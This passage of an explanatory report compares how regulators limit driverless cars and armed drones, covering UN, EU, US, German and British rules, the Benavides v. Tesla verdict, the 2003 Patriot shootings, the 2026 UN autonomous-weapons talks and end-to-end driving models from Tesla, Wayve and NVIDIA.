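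Some details are unsettled. In September 2026, the British delegation circulated a list of open questions on what should happen to a feature after its car leaves the ODD and what the car should record, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Another British paper identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. Governments may not adopt the official guidance until March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026)), after the regulation is due to take effect. The first approvals will probably depend heavily on the judgement of the authorities that grant them.

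China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, is more prescriptive and applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027. If the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the system must be capable of changing lanes and aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It may stop in its lane only if a severe failure makes pulling over unsafe. A car that can only brake therefore can't meet the standard, whereas the draft UN guidance accepts a wider range of outcomes.

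### Who is a competent and careful driver?

The human benchmark is the least precise part of the UN rules. Draft guidance treats it as a general concept, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers explain how they define the benchmark driver and apply that definition, taking national differences into account. No single method is presumed to be better. One company might compare its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers, while another might compare its car's reactions with a model of an attentive driver.

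Carmakers and consumer advocates both object to this. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, argues that the standard gives neither a baseline nor a way to show that a car meets it. Consumer Reports (2026), which wants stricter regulation, asks for objective criteria too. The carmakers also object to the flat requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause" collisions, because sensors can be blocked and other people behave unpredictably.

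A vague benchmark makes a limited domain more attractive. A manufacturer can more easily describe how a careful person drives in a motorway queue than how one drives everywhere, and can defend that description more confidently. EU law defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD, so the manufacturer of a city shuttle doesn't have to compare it with human drivers on mountain roads. This isn't always an advantage, because human drivers may already have very few serious crashes in the conditions the manufacturer chooses.

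### Limits written into the rule itself

An earlier UN rule left manufacturers much less choice. Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 feature for motorways. It originally capped the speed at 60 km/h and allowed the system only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. Amendments in 2022 raised the cap to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes, but still limited the system to those roads.

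Under Regulation No. 157, the manufacturer sets the operating conditions that make up the ODD "within the boundaries fixed by this regulation" (quoted in a paper by the French transport ministry's infrastructure directorate, DGITM, 2022). A company with excellent evidence for city streets could not use this regulation to get approval for them, but it could apply under Regulation No. 185. BMW's traffic-jam system is limited to 60 km/h, the maximum speed allowed by the original version of Regulation No. 157.

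The EU took a middle course by approving particular uses. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles in three cases:

- carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area
- travelling "hub-to-hub" on a predefined route with fixed ends
- parking themselves, known as automated valet parking

Vehicles approved under the regulation can operate only within those uses. A private car that drives itself anywhere its owner likes doesn't fit any of them. The approved vehicles also relied on an EU small-series scheme that allowed no more than 1,500 registrations of each type a year.

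In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* opened the way to unlimited numbers of driverless cars, but only for valet parking. It sets a maximum speed of 30 km/h and requires the car to avoid every collision with a person or obstacle that enters its path in the direction of travel. This requirement is reasonable in a car park because a slow car can stop quickly. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car stops in about 10 metres from 30 km/h but needs about 127 metres from 130 km/h. Someone can still step out less than 10 metres ahead, but the car can slow down where its view is blocked without holding up motorway traffic.

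The amendment is more flexible about where valet parking is allowed. The original text allowed it only "within predefined parking facilities", while the new one refers to parking within an ODD. Under the amendment, a car that only appears to have left its ODD, for example because of a brief error in its estimated position, can continue once it confirms that it is still inside. If it recognises damage or misuse, it must go directly to a minimal risk condition.

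In this case the law rewards a narrow system unusually clearly. A manufacturer that limits its system to parking speeds can sell as many cars as it likes, while the maker of a robotaxi for a predefined area still faces the cap. The Commission gave technical reasons, including that production-ready parking systems already existed, so it was influencing the industry as well as responding to what it could already do.

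### Permits for particular places

An approved vehicle may still need permission for where it drives. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ties the permit to the car's operational design domain (ODD). An applicant for commercial deployment has to identify the ODD and certify that its cars are incapable of driving themselves outside it, so a warning in the owner's manual isn't enough. The company has to apply for an amendment to add freeways, fog or another county.

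A company can therefore start charging passengers in a small area and widen it in stages, as Waymo did. Regulators can also tighten the limits. In August 2023, after several crashes, the DMV asked Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, to halve its fleet in San Francisco, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. Two months later the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. In November 2026, Waymo faced a narrower measure, a restriction on its freeway driving. A company whose permit consists of separate conditions may lose one and keep operating under the rest.

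Germany instead splits the decision between federal and state authorities. Under a 2021 law, the Federal Motor Transport Authority first approves the vehicle. The responsible authority in each state then approves a "defined operating area", the public roads where the vehicle may run. The vehicle must also be registered, and a human technical supervisor must be able to switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. One vehicle approval can support many local ones, and an official who knows a junction is dangerous can object to including it in an operating area without reopening the vehicle's approval.

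Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle's self-driving features for particular locations and circumstances, in which they must be able to drive safely and legally. The Act's safety principles must be designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, called the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

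| Place | Form of the limit | How a company widens it |
|---|---|---|
| California | ODD declared in the permit application | Amended permit |
| Germany | Operating area approved by the responsible state authority | Approval of another area |
| Britain | Locations and circumstances in the authorisation | Varied or new authorisation |

The UN drafters are also making the ODD less dependent on location. Under proposed guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, a manufacturer might not need to modify the ODD when it enters a new area with conditions it has already considered, though different traffic laws or local driving habits could make a change necessary. A company could then define its ODD as, for example, "urban roads up to 50 km/h in dry or wet weather" and use that definition in one city after another. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants similar flexibility in the United States,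 so that a small change to the ODD doesn't require full recertification.

### What US federal law leaves open

Manufacturers can sell cars without prior federal approval. They certify for themselves that each vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. None sets a performance standard for automated driving or requires an ODD, so a company can meet them all without saying where its software works.

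The standards can still obstruct new designs, for example by assuming that a car has pedals. NHTSA's research project on the problem examined 81 standards, according to its *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025). On 3 June 2026 the agency published 14 final rules that removed obsolete text from the standards, as Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reported. These rules don't specify how well an ADS must drive.

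NHTSA's main power is over cars already on the road. If a vehicle has a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, the manufacturer must notify owners and fix it for free, and NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer refuses. For automated driving, the fix is often a software update, which can also tighten an existing limit. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because the controls on its Autopilot driver-assistance system might not be enough to prevent misuse. The update added warnings and checks on drivers.

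To find such defects, NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. In 2026 it sought to renew the reporting scheme with streamlined requirements. Consumer Reports wants each report to show whether the car was outside its ODD, whether it had begun a fallback and whether a remote person was involved. It also wants companies to report how many miles their systems drive, because a crash rate can't be calculated from a count of crashes alone. Knowing whether crashes happened inside the ODD would be especially useful for judging limits, because it would help distinguish a system that isn't good enough for its stated domain from one that doesn't stay within it.

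Beyond recalls, NHTSA mostly offers voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it opened a year-long consultation on updating that guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and driverless deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act in Congress in February 2026. According to Sidley, the bill would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aim to replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework.

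The unresolved issue is whether anyone outside the company should review a safety case before deployment. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The carmakers' alliance replies that advance approval does not fit the American system, that NHTSA lacks the legal authority and technical infrastructure for it, and that long reviews would delay safer vehicles. The alliance has a point about capacity, but audits after deployment would find a poorly chosen limit only after the public had been exposed to it.

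### Benavides v. Tesla

The most prominent American verdict about an unenforced limit involved a car that needed a human driver. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. At the end of the road, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

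Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to supervise it all the time. Tesla's manual advised drivers to use Autopilot's steering function on controlled-access highways, which have no crossroads or stop signs. But the software let McGee turn it on where he was driving.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla could have prevented this. The car already had satellite positioning and a map, so software could have checked the type of road and blocked the system from starting. General Motors was already selling Super Cruise, a system that worked only on mapped highways. In 2017, two years before the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that Tesla and other manufacturers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

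Tesla blamed McGee alone. He was speeding, he had taken his eyes off the road, and he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed. The company said no car in 2019, or at the time of the trial, would have prevented the crash. In an earlier investigation, it had told the safety board that ODD limits don't apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them.

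It is hard to know what would have happened with a lockout. McGee might still have dropped his phone and reached for it, but he would have been steering the car himself, and people who are steering are less likely to look down for several seconds. Pressing the accelerator overrode the speed control but left the automatic steering on, so he could have been misusing the car while also relying on it. The case for a lockout therefore doesn't depend on showing that Autopilot caused everything that went wrong.

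In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial. Tesla had already said it would appeal.

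One jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and this jury also heard claims about Tesla's warnings and marketing, so nobody can say how much of the award was for the missing lockout. But the case gives manufacturers a reason to enforce the limits they state. If a manual says which roads a system is for, a plaintiff can use the manual to show that the company knew the system was riskier on other roads. A company that states a limit but relies on drivers to observe it may fare worse in court than one whose software checks the road.

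Lockouts have drawbacks too. A map error could disable the system on a suitable highway, and a driver who is used to lane-keeping help might lose it on a rural road where it would have prevented a crash. A manufacturer that had measured these drawbacks could cite them more convincingly in its defence than one that had simply left the choice to the driver.

### How much narrowness the law causes

A manufacturer seeking approval benefits from defining its system's limits precisely. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation told NHTSA that "a loosely defined ODD increases the manufacturer's validation burden", and that companies therefore already have a strong incentive to be precise. But an ODD can be precise enough to test and still be very large, such as one that includes every public road in California below the snow line.

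The new UN rules don't require a small domain either. Autonomous Vehicle International describes a framework that covers uses from highways to cities, and a manufacturer with enough evidence could seek approval for both. Regulation No. 157 and the EU's list of uses do set narrow limits, which a company can't exceed just by providing better evidence. California's permit is closer to the new UN rules, and the DMV has approved a domain for Waymo that covers much of the state's population.

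In 2020 Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in suburbs of Phoenix, but only within a small mapped area. Arizona had no permit tied to a declared ODD, so state law can't explain why the company stayed within that area. Engineering reasons, such as the need for maps and local testing, are more likely. Fear of lawsuits could also have played a part, but Waymo could have been sued over a crash inside the area too.

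Manufacturers can also avoid a domain limit by requiring a person to supervise the car all the time, since neither Regulation No. 185 nor California's driverless permits then apply. A company can sell a Level 2 system that works on almost any street, with the driver as its safety measure, while a robotaxi company has to justify each condition in which its cars drive alone. The law thus rewards Level 2 companies for accepting an authority limit, under which the system may go anywhere but a person has to stay in charge.

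That arrangement puts much of the risk on the driver. The UN rule on driver assistance, published on EUR-Lex, accepts that a system may not be able to follow every country's traffic rules, and relies on the driver's continued involvement to make up for this. Whether the driver or the system starts a manoeuvre, "the responsibility remains with the driver". The rule also acknowledges that drivers may rely too much on the system, and that this becomes more likely as the system improves. After a car has handled many junctions correctly, its driver has little reason to expect it to fail at the next one.

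Driverless systems can also shift blame to the person in the driver's seat when they reach the edge of their domain. Under the British Act, that person is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives while an authorised feature is engaged. If the feature issues a request to take over, the immunity ends after a transition period. A manufacturer could therefore reduce its own legal exposure by making the feature hand over early and frequently. A request at the first drops of rain might be sensible caution, or it might leave a distracted person responsible for a situation that the car could have handled better. To distinguish the two, regulators would need to know how often each system hands over and what happens in the following minute.

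## Limits on armed drones

The most important limits on an armed drone concern what it may attack and who decides, because it does damage on purpose, while a delivery drone's limits are there to prevent accidents. Limits on area and duration are domain limits, limits on the kinds of target and the number of attacks are action limits, and a rule that a person must approve an attack is an authority limit.

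A UN group of governmental experts (GGE) worked on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) from 2024 to 2026. Its draft, *Rolling text* (2025), defines such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target's parameters beforehand. Under the draft, states should limit the weapon's types of target, how long and where it operates, and the number of engagements. They should keep it within a defined perimeter, use it only against military objects, and make sure that it can be deactivated in time or can disable itself. It should also be unable to change its mission significantly by itself, for example through machine learning in flight. The group changed the text before adopting it in September 2026, but the draft is still a useful list of what a state could restrict.

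An authority limit can involve a person at different points:

| Arrangement | What the person decides | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | Whether to attack this particular target | The drone can't start a new attack |
| Supervision | The limits, and whether to cancel an attack | Nobody can cancel, so the drone needs a rule on whether to continue |
| Limits set in advance | Only the kinds of target, area, time and number of attacks | The drone carries on within those limits |

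Many drones combine these. If a person picks a vehicle and the drone then follows it unaided, the drone arguably falls outside the draft's definition because it didn't select the target.

### Why a target profile isn't enough

A weapon that selects its own targets compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, a description of the kind of object it may attack. Under international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, whether an attack is lawful also depends on facts that the profile leaves out.

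The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. A tank fits the same target profile whether its crew is fighting or has just surrendered, and soldiers and farmers may drive the same model of lorry. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. That advantage depends on the commander's plan, which a drone's camera can't show. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

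A drone whose recognition system works equally well everywhere can still be much more dangerous in one place than another. Suppose the drone recognises 95% of military lorries, mistakes 2% of civilian lorries for military ones, and attacks every lorry it classes as military. Near the front line, among 20 military lorries and 5 civilian ones, it would attack on average 19 military lorries and 0.1 civilian ones. On a supply road with 20 military lorries and 1,000 civilian ones, it would still attack 19 military lorries on average, but also 20 civilian ones, so more than half of its attacks would be mistakes.

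Limits on area, time and number of attacks address different parts of this problem. A small area lets a commander check who is there before launch. A short duration keeps that check from going out of date, which happened to Amazon's morning scan when a crane went up in Arizona. A cap on the number of attacks limits the damage an error can do before anyone notices it.

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that people make mistakes too, especially when tired or under fire. Russia told a UN preparatory meeting in September 2026 that these weapons could reduce harm and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Better recognition would help tell military targets from civilian ones. But someone still has to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and a commander can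 do that in advance only if conditions are unlikely to change much before the attack.

### What the US directive requires

The US Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must also complete its attacks within the time and area the commanders and operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator, much as a driverless car at the edge of its domain stops or requests help.

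The directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article about the 2012 version from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Instead, anyone in the department who wants to develop an autonomous weapon has to pass a review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. One exemption covers human-supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to handle one by one.

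A rule from 2012 covers uncrewed vehicles carrying semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has chosen. If communications fail, the weapon must not select new targets by itself. The rule is stricter than a civil lost-link procedure in one respect, because it restricts what the machine may decide as well as where it may go.

Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group to oversee the process, but no major new restrictions. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive still allows waivers and doesn't apply to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. A flexible policy can suit weapons as different as a ship's missile defence and a small attack drone, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the department is applying the policy strictly, because they rarely see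 the reviews.

The policy may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the department 90 days to update the directive, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026), a Xinhua report based on the Washington Post's reporting. The government had published no new version by late September. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tighter definitions, because people routinely confuse autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous and supervised ones. The confusion matters because a weapon's category can determine whether it needs a senior review.

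### The Red Cross position, and the case against it

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding international rules on autonomous weapons. On 12 May 2021 it recommended that states prohibit some of these weapons and strictly regulate the rest, according to ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*. It repeated the proposal in March 2026. ICRC (2026) would ban weapons whose functioning and effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and weapons designed or used to target humans directly. It would limit the rest by type of target and by duration, scale and area of operation.

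A ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly would still allow a drone to attack a tank and kill the crew inside, because the tank is the target. The ban is easier to defend as a rule about target profiles, the descriptions a weapon uses to recognize targets, because a tank is a military object almost wherever it is, while a person with a rifle may be a soldier, a police officer, a farmer or someone trying to surrender.

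The ICRC argues that states should act before these weapons cause widespread suffering, as states did with blinding lasers. Opponents argue that an early rule may prohibit something useful or become obsolete. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of human control, and the United States has preferred voluntary norms.

Another objection is that approving every shot can be impractical. If 20 drones reach a base within one minute and an operator needs 10 seconds to approve each shot, the operator can approve only six in that time. Letting the defence fire automatically is easiest to justify in this case, because the targets are incoming weapons, usually with nobody aboard, and the defenders can limit the firing to a small area.

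Developers of attack drones more often cite jamming. If a drone needs approval during its final approach and the enemy cuts the radio link, it will probably miss its target. But an operator can often choose the target before the link fails and let the drone finish the approach. Jamming therefore weakens the case for requiring last-second approval more than the case for having a person choose each target. Once the link is lost, however, the operator cannot cancel the attack if, for example, a school bus pulls up beside the target. A state that relies on approval before the link is lost needs a strict limit on the time between approval and impact.

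### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The most thoroughly investigated failure of this kind involved an air-defence missile system rather than a drone. The American Patriot system uses software to classify the aircraft and missiles its radar detects. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that appeared to be targeting his aircraft, but nobody was hurt.

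The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery checked for the coded radio reply that identifies friendly aircraft and received none. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's crew, Kevin Main and David Williams.

The UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004. Investigators found that the classification rules were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile used worldwide, although Iraq posed a much narrower threat. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so its crew had a poorer picture of the airspace than they should have.

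The crew had about a minute to decide. They had completed their training, but it focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. According to the inquiry, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. The crew had also followed their rules of engagement, so better compliance wouldn't have prevented the shooting.

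On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance and reported in 2005 that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that batteries had too little information from other sensors. The system was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

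It also pointed out that there were many chances for a mistake, since coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles. If the chance of shooting down a friendly aircraft were only 1 in 20,000 per sortie, two losses would be expected. Heavy automation made more sense for the massed missile attacks Patriot was designed for than for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

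The Tornado's crew died even though people made the decision to fire. The operators had little information except the software's classification, so their approval was a weak check on it. A drone operator who sees only a box around a "military vehicle" on a screen would be in a similar position. For approval to be useful, the operator needs independent information, enough time, and training in how the system goes wrong.

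### How much autonomy drones in Ukraine use

In Ukraine, software increasingly helps drones navigate and follow a target after the radio link fails. Published evidence suggests that people still choose most targets.

In a March 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar found partial autonomy in Ukraine's systems but no fully autonomous weapons in regular use. Drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets about 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for manually flown ones. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit needs an average of about 1.3 drones per hit instead of 6.7. This gives units a strong incentive to automate the final approach, which a drone can fly without selecting the target itself.

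Some systems leave more decisions to the drones. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times to coordinate groups of drones, typically three at a time. People authorised the attacks, and the drones worked out when each of them would strike. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. The agency had examined captured equipment, but it had an interest in publicising Russian weapons, and its examination doesn't show how often Russian units use this capability.

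By November 2026, activists were saying that armed drones able to strike independently had been used in some conflicts but were not yet widespread, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. These activists want a ban, so they have little reason to understate the problem. But their statement is about conflict zones in general and includes no count for Ukraine.

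Even a detailed inspection might not show how much autonomy a drone had in a particular attack. Video of a drone hitting a lorry looks much the same whether a person or the software chose the lorry. A software update could remove an approval step without changing the drone's appearance. Any treaty that requires human approval would therefore need records of who decided what, and armies at war are unlikely to share those willingly.

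### The UN talks at the end of 2026

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The expert group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Its chair told the preparatory meeting that the agreed elements included human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute. Citing the Washington Post, Tan reported that US and Russian diplomats had removed requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, and that people review military targets identified by AI before a strike.

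Those deletions matter because the remaining text relies heavily on human judgement. A commander can't set sensible limits on a weapon that behaves unpredictably, and the Patriot shootings show that a human decision may add little if no one properly reviews the target.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). In Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold of the advocacy group Lex International describes how the proposal changed during the review conference in Geneva that November:

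| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument that includes "prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The final decision, on 21 November, gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

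Løvold argues that states wanting binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the convention. Governments agreed treaties this way on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but neither the United States nor Russia joined them. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set strict limits on target types, area and duration without either country's consent, but it would bind them only if they joined.

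## The case for general driving skill learned from data

All the limits described so far depend on someone deciding in advance what a machine may encounter or do. Critics of narrow limits think nobody can do this well for public roads. They would rather train one large model on so much varied driving that it can handle unfamiliar scenes, as an experienced driver does. Tesla and the British company Wayve build their driving software this way, and the chip company NVIDIA supplies models for others to use.

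### Too many situations to list

NVIDIA argues that the hardest problems for a robotaxi are rare, complex situations that developers struggle to anticipate. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, showed several in his talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). One Tesla avoided a large puddle by driving through the oncoming lane, which was visibly clear for a long way. Another waited for the last of a group of chickens to cross the road. A third backed up and went around geese that were sitting in its path.

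A rule against entering the oncoming lane would have sent the first car through the puddle. Engineers could add an exception for puddles, but they would have to specify how deep the water must be and how far ahead the car must be able to see, then write similar exceptions for fallen branches and broken glass. Elluswamy said of writing code to work out what a bird intends, "It's basically impossible and people shouldn't be doing it." Tesla chose these clips, so they show what its software can do but not how often it gets such scenes wrong.

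Elluswamy also objects to the boundary between perception and planning. Suppose the perception software estimates a 70% chance that an object on the road is a plastic bag and a 30% chance that it is a lump of concrete. If it passes only the likelier label to the planner, the car drives over the object. But if braking carries a penalty of 5 points and hitting concrete a penalty of 100, driving on has an expected penalty of 30, so the car should brake. Engineers can pass the probabilities along, but Elluswamy says this works poorly in practice because every later stage has to handle them correctly. An end-to-end system has no hand-written boundary between perception and planning, so training determines what information it keeps.

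The third complaint is that expanding city by city is slow. Waymo's first steps towards a German service were to map a city's streets and test there with specialist drivers, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). A company that opened ten cities a year in this way would need 50 years to reach 500. Wayve (2026) reports that it drove in more than 500 cities in one year, with people supervising, without first training its model on those cities. Waymo replies in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that detailed maps speed up its validation and help when visibility is poor.

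Advocates often compare their models to human drivers, who can move to a new city and drive there the same day. Wayve's software learns from experience in a similar way, according to the University of Cambridge, where its co-founder Alex Kendall did his research. The comparison is fair as a goal, but regulators let people drive in unfamiliar cities partly because they have decades of records of how licensed drivers perform there, and they have none for a new model.

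### What Wayve's road trip showed

The best public evidence that one model can drive in many places comes from Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025). Wayve took a single model to 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia in 90 days, without using detailed maps or geofences or retraining the model along the way. The company had no earlier data from 14% of the cities (about 13), and only small amounts from carmakers and other partners for another 47%.

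People supervised all of the more than 10,000 hours of driving, and Wayve's account doesn't include how often they took over. Even at an average of 30 mph, 10,000 hours is about 300,000 miles, roughly a thousandth of the distance in the easiest of the RAND tests. The trip shows that the model can handle ordinary driving in unfamiliar cities, which is impressive, but it provides little evidence about rare and serious failures.

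Elluswamy made a similar claim about China, saying that the first version Tesla released there had learned from "literally zero China data". In one clip, a car met an oncoming vehicle on a narrow mountain road and reversed a long way until there was room to pass.

General skill may also transfer between vehicles. Autonomous Vehicle International reported that Wayve's software performed eight times better on a new type of car after training on 100 hours of extra data from it. That is little data by the field's standards, but the size of the improvement also means that the software drove the new car much worse before the extra training.

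### How developers train an end-to-end system

Training usually starts with imitation. Developers collect recordings of people driving. For each recorded moment, the model receives what the cameras saw and predicts a path, and the training program adjusts the model to reduce the error:

error = average of (predicted path − human driver's path)²

Training adjusts the whole network, working backwards from the planned path to the layers that process the images. Those layers therefore learn to keep the details that matter for steering and braking, whether or not engineers have named them.

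A model trained to imitate human drivers can learn to respond to the wrong cues. Tesla's network reduces roughly two billion tokens (small units of data) to two outputs, the next steering command and the next acceleration. With so much input, a model could learn to brake because tree branches are shaking. Tesla tries to prevent this by training on a wide range of rare events from its customers' cars. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy explained that some small networks search for particular kinds of scene, while other software finds moments when the model's prediction differed from what happened.

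A second problem is that small mistakes can compound. Human drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of recovering from it. Suppose a model makes ten decisions a second and has a 0.1% chance of an error at each one. If it always recovers immediately, it will make an average of 0.2 errors in 20 seconds. If its first error puts it in an unfamiliar situation where every later decision is also wrong, the average is about 19. A model can therefore predict human driving very well on recordings and still drive badly.

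Developers deal with this by letting the model practise in simulation, where its mistakes affect what happens next. In reinforcement learning, the model tries different actions, and training makes those that score well more likely. Tesla's simulator is itself a neural network, which generates video for eight cameras in response to the car's actions. Tesla can replay an old failure with new software or make a car in a recorded scene cut in front. Waymo (2026) describes a similar simulator that generates both camera and lidar data for scenes such as a vehicle driving the wrong way.

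Simulation is probably the right remedy for compounding errors, because a simulator can produce as many small drifts towards the kerb as training requires. It is less convincing for very rare events, because a simulator trained on recordings also has few examples of them and may get the physics or other drivers' reactions wrong.

### Models that write down their reasons

Some newer systems start with a vision-language model, already trained on large amounts of images and text. Developers train it to produce a driving path as well, which makes it a vision-language-action model. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes these models as particularly promising for rare and ambiguous scenes, because they combine broad knowledge of the world with step-by-step reasoning. For example, a model trained on text about fire engines may handle an unusual one better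 than a model trained only on a few examples from the road.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, describes such a model. The model receives two seconds of video from two front cameras, along with the car's recent motion. It then writes a short explanation, for example that the car is moving slightly right to avoid construction barriers, and plans about six seconds of driving. A separate part of the model produces the path by refining random values in a few steps.

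With the explanation, the whole process takes 99 milliseconds instead of 29. At 20 m/s, the car travels another 1.4 metres in those extra 70 milliseconds. This is a small drawback if the explanation improves the decision, but it leaves little time for longer reasoning in an emergency.

NVIDIA used 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries. It also prepared 700,000 clips with written reasons for the driver's decisions. Free-form explanations often mention irrelevant facts, such as sunny weather, or events that happened after the decision. To avoid this, NVIDIA had human labellers list the possible causes using only the two seconds before a decision. The labellers then watched the next six seconds, chose the driver's decision from a fixed list, and explained it using only the causes they had listed. Another AI model labelled most of the clips by a similar method.

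After training the model to imitate human drivers, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers for the same scene, and the training program gives more weight to those that score above the group's average. Scores of 5, 4 and 3, for example, might give weights of 67%, 24% and 9%. The score depends on the quality of the explanation, whether the path matches it, and whether the path is smooth, free of collisions and close to the human driver's.

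### How well did it handle hard scenes?

NVIDIA compared the model with a version trained on the same clips that produced only a path. It first measured how far the predicted paths were from the human driver's on difficult recordings, then let both versions drive in 75 difficult simulated scenes of 20 seconds each.

| Test | Path only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Path error on hard recordings | 0.99 m | 0.87 m |
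| Simulated scenes in which the car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Simulated scenes with a close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Distance between incidents in simulation | 0.38 km | 0.50 km |

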